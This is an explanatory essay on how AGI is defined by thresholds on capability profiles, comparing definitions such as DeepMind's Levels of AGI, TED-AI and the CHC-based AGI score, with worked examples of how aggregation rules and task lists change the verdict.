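# Defining AGI by a threshold on a capability profile, and measuring whether humans keep any advantage

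## What a capability profile is and how a threshold is set on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of what the human mind can do, about as well as people do it, unlike a system built for one kind of problem, such as chess. Its exact meaning is not settled. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that tests AI models, gives the common definition as a system that matches or exceeds people "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks", and lists rival definitions, including one based on a profit of $100 billion. Many definitions try to be more precise by listing abilities, scoring the system and some people on each one, and setting a level that the scores must reach.

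Mark Gubrud used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He was concerned with machines that could replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin later edited a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". They asked friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion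 to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers "2002 or so". Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was less happy with the word "general", because any real intelligence is better at some problems than at others.

If no system is ever fully general, a definition of AGI has to set a threshold somewhere, and people were setting it at the human level before the term existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted machines whose range of problems would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (reprinted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, 2025). In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, Benjamin Todd concedes that breadth and skill are both continuous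 and that any cut-off is arbitrary. He still favours the human level because AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, whereas AI that can do nearly everything people do works more like an addition to the labour force and could also take over AI research. That argument supports a threshold somewhere in the human range but doesn't settle which person's abilities should set it.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and rejects the human-level mark altogether. It argues that people differ by schooling, culture and access to tools, and that human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks, so "human-level" is only "a sociological comparison". This seems a fair objection to using human level as a theory of general problem-solving, but it is much weaker against a capability profile, which is meant to compare a system with specified people on specified tasks.

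### The profile, and why it comes out jagged

A capability profile is a vector of scores for one system, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), with one score for each ability or kind of task, measured against human performance. Burnell and colleagues propose that xₖ be the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms on ability k. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, also describe a system by a vector, but they want each entry to be a level of difficulty rather than a pass rate. They compare this to the high jump, where we can predict how an athlete who can clear two metres will do at three, but can predict very little from an 85% success rate without knowing the heights of the bars. Most benchmark scores are also success rates that don't specify the difficulty of the tasks.

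On either scale, the entries in a profile record only how well a system performs. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which is thinking by similar processes. A system can have one without the other, and a profile is evidence only of the first.

A short capability profile is usually enough to assess an adult. An employer who tests an applicant's programming doesn't also test whether the applicant can recognise a chair, because, as Prunty and colleagues point out, job candidates nearly always share the basic capacities to perceive, reason and communicate. That inference fails for AI systems because their profiles are jagged, far above human level on some abilities and below it on others. Prunty and colleagues' example is systems that have more factual knowledge than any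 individual but are still fragile when they have to perceive and act in visually complex surroundings. Todd's list from early 2026 had models at expert level on coding tasks that take several hours, but worse than almost anyone at managing a job that takes more than a couple of days. Specific examples like these go out of date within months.

The word "jagged" first described finer-grained unevenness, between neighbouring tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants an AI system. It improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A profile with ten entries will not show this unevenness, because each entry pools tasks at which the system excels with tasks at which it fails. This matters a good deal for any claim that people have no advantage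 left.

### From a profile to a verdict

A profile doesn't answer yes or no until someone adds a threshold rule. A conjunctive rule requires every score to reach the mark m, so the lowest score decides:

min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ≥ m

A compensatory rule requires only that a weighted average reach it, so a high score can make up for a low one:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ m, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

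Take two invented systems, with scores given as percentiles of the same human sample and the mark at the median, 50.

| | Reasoning | Memory | Perception | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Jagged system | 95 | 70 | 15 | 60 | 15 |

With equal weights, both systems average 60 and pass. If the lowest score must reach the mark, the even system passes but the jagged one fails, since about 85% of the sample do better than it on perception. A range of generalised means lies between the plain average and the minimum. If perception gets half the total weight and the other two abilities a quarter each, the jagged system's average drops to 48.75, just short of the mark, while the even system's stays at 60 whatever the weights. Many verbal definitions ask for "most" or "virtually all" tasks, which means counting how many scores reach the mark and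 ignoring how far the rest fall short. If two abilities out of three are enough, the jagged system passes again.

The right rule depends on how real tasks draw on the abilities. Prunty and colleagues describe some tasks where a strength can make up for a weakness and others where it can't. Someone who forgets planned errands can compensate with structured planning, but excellent spatial reasoning won't let a person drive a car if they can't carry out the learned movements. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that bottlenecks matter for general intelligence, and that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties they list would probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. They say that the link from each faculty to practical work still needs empirical study. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) warns that using a strength to cover for a profound weakness can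 produce "a brittle illusion of general capability".

A conjunctive rule has its own problems, though. If the thresholds are set at the median, most people would fail it. Half of a sample beats the median on any one ability, but fewer beat it on all of them. If the abilities are independent, one person in eight does so when there are three abilities, and about one in a thousand when there are ten. Real abilities correlate, so the true share is larger, but it stays below half unless the correlation is perfect. A system at the median on every ability is therefore unusually well-rounded, and saying it "matches the median person" understates its ability. Measurement error is another problem. If a system truly above the mark has a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests, and the errors are independent, it has only a 60% chance of passing all ten.

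An advantage of a conjunctive rule, which requires each score to meet its own threshold, is that it doesn't need to convert points on one ability into points on another. An average assumes that ten points of memory equal some definite number of points of reasoning, and it is hard to see where that number would come from. Even the carefully built scales of Prunty and colleagues don't provide one, because they define the levels separately for each ability. A task rated 4 for working memory need not be as hard, in absolute terms, as one rated 4 for theory of mind (working out what other people think).

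Examiners have long faced this choice. Onishi et al. (2018) used three years of results from the Japan Primary Care Association's board examination to study the consequences of requiring a pass in every part and of letting the parts compensate for one another. The four parts are a clinical encounter, communication skills, a multiple-choice paper and a portfolio. A doctor who excels on the written paper but can't talk to patients is a small-scale example of a jagged profile. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, list the choice between the two rules among the standard issues in setting a pass mark. They say plainly that there is no "true" pass mark to discover, because every method rests on judgement. Their first step is to say which decisions the mark will be used for, a step that one-sentence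 definitions of AGI tend to skip.

### No remaining human advantage

Some claims about AI go beyond any mark in the middle of the human range and hold that people have no advantage left. To state that exactly, fix a class of tasks T, a reference group of people R, and a set of test conditions c. Write s(A, t, c) for the score of system A on task t under those conditions, and s(p, t, c) for the score of person p. The claim is then:

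for every task t in T and every person p in R, s(A, t, c) ≥ s(p, t, c)

In other words, on each task the system does at least as well as the best person in the group at that task, who may be a different person each time. I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" is stricter. It requires a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

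By comparison, a threshold could require a score at or above the median on each ability. A system exactly at the median does worse than about half of the group, so people keep a large advantage on every ability in the profile. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile shrinks that advantage but doesn't remove it, because a city with a million adults still has ten thousand who are better at any given ability. Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten of their faculties as able to match almost anyone in the human sample, but add that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capability. They also consider requiring a score at or above the best in the sample, which would be a stronger test, but it is difficult to put error bars on a maximum.

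A system can also lead on an ability while trailing a person on one of the tasks used to measure it. Suppose an ability score is the average of two tasks. The system scores 90 and 40 on them, and the best person scores 60 on both. The system leads 65 to 60 on the ability, but the person leads by 20 points on the second task. So a system could beat every living person on every entry of its profile while people still did some things better. If no one in the group leads the system on any task, however, then no one leads it on an average of those tasks.

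A claim of this form is also much easier to refute than to establish. One person who does reliably better on one task in T refutes it, whereas a test covers only a finite number of tasks and people, so failing to find a human lead is stronger evidence when the search is broader. The claim's scope depends on T. If T contains only tasks that a computer can mark automatically, the claim may be true but not cover most of what people do for a living. The claim is also about who does better, which is separate from comparative advantage, the economists' account of who should do which work.

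### What every definition has to choose

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The rule for combining the scores is a fourth parameter.

Definitions differ over whether physical, social or self-monitoring skills count, and over how well-defined a task has to be. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is partial. A test with a fixed answer key removes much of that conflict and uncertainty. Definitions also differ over which people to compare AI with. One set, reprinted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), puts "AI" at the level of an average human and "AI+"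 above the most intelligent human. Todd objects that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, since employers hire specialists.

Test conditions get the least attention but can change the result a lot. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and tools. Even then, a tool can change what a test measures. With internet access, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of search. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that people, too, do much better at mathematics with pencil and paper, and better still with Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics. Practice is harder to equalise, because published psychological tests, or close copies of them, are likely to be in a language model's training data, as Prunty and colleagues note, while a human participant may be seeing the items for the first time. Time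 and cost matter too, since a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is worth more than an equally accurate one that needs six hours.

Some well-known definitions differ widely on these choices. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Müller and Bostrom's 2016 definition of "high-level machine intelligence" and one with a much higher threshold, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites also use the term "high-level machine intelligence", but they define it much more demandingly than Müller and Bostrom do.

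| Definition | Tasks | People | Conditions | How many must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Intellectual activities | Anyone, "however clever" | None given | All |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military operations that need a mind | Not specified | None given | "Essentially any" |
| High-level machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom) | Human professions | A typical human | None given | Most |
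| High-level machine intelligence (expert surveys) | Tasks that workers do | Human workers | Machines unaided, and cheaper | Every one |
| TED-AI | Cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | The best human professionals | None given | "Virtually all" |

Aguilera Briones tested one claim under several families of AGI definition to see how much the verdict changed. The claim was that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and the evidence came from 2024 and 2025 sources. The claim was supported only under a definition based on task performance. It was not supported under definitions based on human psychometric tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring,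 so the individual verdicts are open to dispute. But the claim and evidence were the same in every case, and more capability data alone would not have made the definitions agree.

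## Levels of AGI: human percentiles, from the median worker to the best expert

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that most people call "Levels of AGI", reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with six levels. People who disagree about where AGI begins can still agree on such a scale. They modeled it on the levels of driving automation, which gave people a common way to discuss cars that drive themselves only some of the time. Theirs was the first widely used grid of this kind, and Burnell and colleagues, whose 2026 framework also comes from Google DeepMind, call it a first step. In Import AI (2023), his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark hoped that policymakers could now point to this definition and move on to larger questions, since people can measure rough human performance. But Morris and colleagues didn't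 say which tasks to measure or how many of them a system has to pass.

### Depth and breadth

The grid has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. Morris and colleagues reduce generality to two columns, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
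|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
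| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The examples reflect the state of AI in 2023, and Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate. They thought the language models of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They think Competent AGI best matches many earlier definitions, but that OpenAI's Charter definition, which concerns economically valuable work, fits Virtuoso AGI better.

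The reference group, "skilled adults", changes from task to task. For writing in English, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This matters a lot for rare skills. Most adults speak no Finnish, so a system that knew a few Finnish phrases would beat the median adult, but it would have to be fluent to match the median Finnish speaker. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on every task would write Finnish like a typical Finn, program like a typical programmer and read contracts like a typical lawyer. No single person can do all of that, so the "median worker" at Level 2 is a different worker for each task.

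Morris and colleagues don't always use this reference group. They estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 is at the Expert level because its images are better than most people could draw. That compares it with the general public, whereas the skilled group for drawing would be people who can draw. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best results. A system's level can therefore depend on who is using it.

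The general column covers only non-physical tasks. The ability to cook in a stranger's kitchen would make a system more general, but AGI doesn't require it. Morris and colleagues also want to test what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They classify a system by what it could do, even if no one has deployed it to do so, so legal or social barriers to deploying it wouldn't stop it from being an AGI.

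A separate scale describes how much of the work people hand over to AI. At autonomy level 0 people do everything themselves. At level 1 AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, and at level 2 it is a consultant that takes on a substantial role when someone asks. At level 3 people and AI collaborate as equals. At level 4 AI leads and people give guidance or do sub-tasks, and at level 5 AI is a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues expected level 5 to need Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, but they stress that people can choose less autonomy than a system's capabilities allow, so an AGI would still count as one if people used it only to answer questions.

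### How many tasks are "most"?

A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks". To see how much depends on the word "most", write xₖ for the system's percentile on task k, and let B(m) be the share of the n tasks on which it reaches the mark m:

B(m) = (number of tasks with xₖ ≥ m) / n

A system reaches the level with mark m if B(m) ≥ q, where q is the share that counts as "most". Different plausible values of q can put the same system at different levels. Suppose a system scores at percentiles 99, 99, 97, 95, 93, 91, 80, 65, 55 and 20 on ten tasks. If q is 60%, it is an Expert AGI, because six of the ten scores are at least 90. If q is 90%, it is only a Competent AGI, because nine scores reach 50 but only six reach 90. If q is 100%, the rule becomes conjunctive, so the score of 20 leaves the system at Emerging.

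Morris and colleagues don't give a value for q, which they treat as an open research question. They think it will be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since people are also uneven across tasks and are still generally intelligent. Yet in the same discussion they say that a system can be assumed to have a given level if it passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at that level. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do but a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't an AGI at some level. That would be right if q were 100%, but if a system is allowed some failures, a critic has to find enough of them to bring the share below q. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required.

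The list of tasks is also unspecified. *AGI Defined*, a summary by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the paper contains neither a list nor a method for choosing one. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. That would make it harder to train a system for the test, but testers would still have to decide what counts as one task, and that choice affects the result even if q is fixed.

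Suppose a list has five tasks: writing, translation, programming, bookkeeping and running a project. A system passes the first three and fails the last two, so it passes 60%. If someone splits programming into five tasks (writing new code, fixing bugs, writing tests, reviewing code and moving a program to another language) and the system passes them all, it passes seven tasks out of nine, or 78%. If someone instead splits running a project into scheduling, assigning work, tracking progress, settling disputes and revising the plan, and the system fails all five, it passes three out of nine, or 33%.

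| List of tasks | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original five | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Programming split into five | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Running a project split into five | 3 of 9 | 33% |

The same system now passes most tasks on two of the lists and fails most on the third. Weighting the tasks would remove this effect if the parts of a task always shared the weight of the whole, but someone would then have to choose the weights, which is no easier than choosing the list.

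Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, see the work of Morris and colleagues as a valuable starting point but treat generality as a matter of degree. They argue that we need to know how general an AI agent is to make reasonable forecasts of its impact. Their scale has six steps:

- G.0: the agent can't do a task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer that ability even to closely related domains.
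- G.2: it masters a family of related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works successfully across several domains that need different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: it works successfully across the majority of human cognitive task domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

They put AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. This scale separates narrow systems better than the DeepMind grid does. A program that plays one game and a program that plays fifty could both sit in the grid's narrow column, but here they are a step apart. The scale helps less near the AGI threshold. If there were a hundred domains, an agent that handled 51 and one that handled 99 would both be at G.4, and anyone could change the count by splitting a domain in two, just as with tasks. The scale also has no percentiles, so the reader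 has to decide how well an agent must perform to "master" a task or work "successfully".

Reporting B(m) at several marks would keep both kinds of information. The invented system with ten scores reaches the 50th percentile on 90% of its tasks, the 90th on 60% and the 99th on 20%. Morris and colleagues similarly ask developers to describe the mix of performance levels in a model's documentation. The figures would still depend on the task list, but nobody would have to agree on q before publishing them.

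A system is Superhuman (Level 5) at a task if it outperforms 100% of people, but the grid's general column requires each level only over most tasks. A Level 5 general system, which Morris and colleagues call artificial superintelligence, could therefore still be worse than many people at some tasks, leaving those people with an advantage there.

### Top experts, on nearly everything

Other definitions require both a higher human level and a larger share of tasks. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that can perform "essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top human expert level" and can also acquire new skills and apply them in new domains. The chapter's table has slightly different wording, with "roughly all" tasks and "expert" rather than "top human expert", and adds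 a requirement that the system work autonomously. Aguirre admits that this is a very high threshold that no human meets, and compares it to the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts. He also names lower grades, from "human-competitive" AI at the average human level to "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy.

Aguirre says that his full AGI fits how people often define the term in the modern literature. Morris and colleagues made nearly the same claim for Competent AGI, whose threshold is the median skilled adult. Both are probably right that many people use the term their way, which is a good reason to ask for the full definition whenever someone says that AGI is close.

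The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and what happens afterwards, defines top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI that matches or beats the best human experts on "virtually all cognitive tasks". The name slightly overstates the requirement, since a system that only tied with the experts would qualify. A reader of a later AI Futures Project update complained that the definition is useless until someone says what "virtually" means, and compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, where reaching 99% is much harder than reaching 98%. "Useless" seems too strong, because the phrase clearly excludes a system that fails a tenth of all tasks. But the comparison is a good one if the last few tasks are the hardest to automate, because a small change in the required share could then move a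 forecast by years.

The definition with the most numerical thresholds comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

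This definition requires a system to pass in every occupation, and to pass in an occupation it must reach the mark on at least 90% of the tasks (q = 90%). Splitting programmers' tasks into finer pieces to manipulate the result can't make up for a failure in accounting, but it can still change whether the system passes in programming. A system could also meet the definition while people kept some advantages in every occupation, because a tenth of the tasks are exempt and a tenth of the professionals are above the mark on the others.

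A footnote to the same article paraphrases the definition as beating "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This is a different standard, because no human would still outperform the AI on those tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasting. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. These dates are for a demanding kind of AGI, so a Competent AGI could arrive much earlier without contradicting the forecasts.

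*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Competent AGI in the DeepMind grid. The match isn't quite right, because the grid compares a system with skilled adults, and as the Finnish example shows, the median human and the median skilled human can perform at very different levels. The paper defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

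Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matches experts across a broad set of tasks, but doesn't surpass them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence between their AGI and their ASI. By Aguirre's definition, the same system could be a full AGI if it matched top experts and did nearly everything.

| Definition | Human mark | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Most |
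| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Median human | Most |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% in every non-physical occupation |
| Full AGI (Aguirre) | Top expert | "Essentially all" |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top experts | "Virtually all" |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Large groups of experts | Virtually all |

Two of these definitions also set the human baseline as of a fixed date. Otherwise, people could keep raising it by using better tools, including AI. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

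Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, which compares a system working alone with the same system working alongside a large group of people. If the two do equally well, the people add nothing. This test would detect contributions that scoring people and the system separately can miss, since a person who does worse than the system at every task might still catch some of its mistakes. They decided against using the test as their definition. It would be harder to meet, perhaps much harder, and they think people would still be needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

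### The lag between the strongest and the weakest ability

As the required share approaches 100%, the date of AGI depends more on a system's weakest ability. By the time that ability reaches the threshold, the system's other abilities may be far beyond the human range. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are and lack only generality.

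A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Measure each ability in standard deviations from the human median, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Suppose that a system's strongest ability is 4 standard deviations above the median, its weakest is 2 below, and both rise by 1 a year. After t years:

strongest = 4 + t

weakest = −2 + t

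The weakest ability reaches the median at t = 2 years, when the strongest is already 6 standard deviations above it. If human scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in a billion scores that high, or roughly eight people alive today. The 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, so the weakest ability doesn't reach it until 3.3 years, when the strongest is 7.3 standard deviations above the median. The weakest reaches the 99th percentile after 4.3 years, when the strongest is 8.3 standard deviations above the median.

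The starting points and speeds are invented, and the assumption that both abilities improve at the same speed matters most. If the weakest ability rose by 2 standard deviations a year while the strongest still rose by 1, the wait would be one year and the strongest would finish at 5. If the weakest rose by only half a standard deviation a year, the wait would be four years and the strongest would finish at 8. Developers might well work hardest on the weakest ability once it was what most held their product back, or it might be the weakest because nobody knows how to improve it. The example also assumes that progress is steady, that no third ability becomes the new weakest, and that no ability speeds up progress in another, as skill at AI research could.

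The calculation also treats each standard deviation as an equal step, even far above the best person, where no human scores exist to define the scale. Percentiles don't help there because they stop at 100. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence has the same problem. It requires a system to be ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, so the scale must extend well past any person.

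Despite these assumptions, the example supports a serious objection to using such a definition in policy. A government that waited for a system's weakest ability to reach the human mark could act years too late on dangers that come from its strongest. A system can help someone break into computers without being good at running long projects. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that let a user gain more control of a computer than they should have. In their view, the systems involved aren't general enough to be AGI. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that the order in which AI gains skills matters, and that gaining strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

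In the AI Futures Project's model, AI first takes over all the coding at an AI company, then all of its AI research, and only then reaches the general threshold, TED-AI. The AI Futures Project calls the model's link between research skill and general ability very rough, but if the order is right, a policy that starts at TED-AI starts after people are no longer needed for AI research. It might also leave little time before superintelligence. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automation of coding within a year, and a 60% chance within three.

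A threshold on a system's weakest ability marks the point at which the system has no large gap left for people to fill, which matters for questions such as whether employers could replace whole jobs. It isn't meant to detect the first dangerous capability. Danger from one ability depends on that ability, sometimes in combination with a few others, and needs its own test and threshold. Morris and colleagues cite a policy that takes this approach, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which tied safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities.

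This reply seems right, but it means that AGI can't also be the main warning sign of AI risk. If the required share of tasks is high, a system could be extremely capable at persuasion, hacking or AI research and still be at Level 1, because too many of its other abilities are below the median of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues come close to treating AGI as the main warning sign when they write that concerns about existential risk are most likely to emerge at the Virtuoso and superintelligence levels.

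## The AGI score built on human intelligence tests

Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, supplies one. The list comes from psychologists, who have studied for more than a century which mental abilities differ from person to person. The paper defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities worth ten points each, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57.

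### Factor analysis and the theory behind the list

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden abilities that could explain why people's scores on many tests are correlated.

Suppose a thousand adults take four tests, and their scores have the following correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The numbers are invented.

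| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Number series | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| General knowledge | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number series | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

Vocabulary and general knowledge go together closely, and so do number series and shape puzzles, but the link between the two pairs is weaker. Two hidden abilities, or factors, would produce this pattern. Write a person's score on test j, measured in standard deviations from the average, as

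zⱼ = λⱼF + eⱼ

where F is the person's level on the factor behind the test, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and eⱼ is everything peculiar to the test, including luck. If the e terms are unrelated to each other and to the factors, the correlation between two tests of the same factor is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For tests of different factors, we also multiply by the correlation between the factors. If that is 0.5, the result is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32, as in the table.

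An analyst infers the factors and loadings from the correlations. The factors come out unnamed, so a psychologist looks at which tests load on each one and chooses a label, such as "acquired knowledge" or "reasoning". In this example the factors also correlate with each other, meaning that people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. When there are several factors, the analyst can repeat the procedure on them to extract a single general factor, g.

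CHC theory has three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The best-known broad abilities are fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity in AI, describes fluid intelligence as the capacity to solve novel problems. Crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge. Ageing gives some independent evidence that these are different abilities. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, summarise studies in which fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life than knowledge does.

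Hendrycks and colleagues chose CHC because they consider it the most empirically validated model of human cognition. They add that, by the 2000s, almost all major individually administered intelligence tests had moved towards designs based on CHC.

### The ten abilities and the scores

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
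| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a face first seen two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
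| Visual processing | Pick out a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading an instruction | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58, so both figures are in use. A third of the 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero. GPT-5 also gained seven points in reasoning and six in mathematics. Just over half of its total comes from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities that benefit most from training on huge amounts of text.

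Hendrycks and colleagues give the ten abilities equal weight, which they describe as a way of staying agnostic about which matter most. They gave no extra weight to on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, because that correlation may not hold for AI systems. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

### How ten points become one or two

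The weights within each ability are harder to justify. Visual processing has four parts, each with its own rule:

| Part | Points | How a system earns them | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4 | 2 points for proficiency at one of five tasks, 4 for all five | 2 |
| Generation | 3 | 1 point each for simple images, complicated images and short videos | 2 |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Both points for proficiency at every task, otherwise none | 0 |
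| Spatial scanning | 1 | The point for proficiency at every task, otherwise none | 0 |

Visual reasoning includes mentally rotating shapes, mentally folding paper and reading charts. To earn the two points for it, a system has to score above 80% on each of five published benchmarks, including SPACE, which tests spatial reasoning. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and the writer Laura Hiscott discuss GPT-5's weak points in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They report that on part of SPACE, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. OpenAI closed about 60% of the gap with people on this benchmark in 15 months, but the AGI score reflects none of that progress. A later model that scores just over 80% on all five benchmarks will gain both points at once.

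The rule for perception has a similar effect. A system that can only recognise objects in photographs gets two points. A system that can also caption pictures and videos and spot what is odd in a photograph gets the same two points if it can't tell whether a video is physically plausible. In 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance on a benchmark for that last skill, according to Khoja and Hiscott, and the pass mark is 85%.

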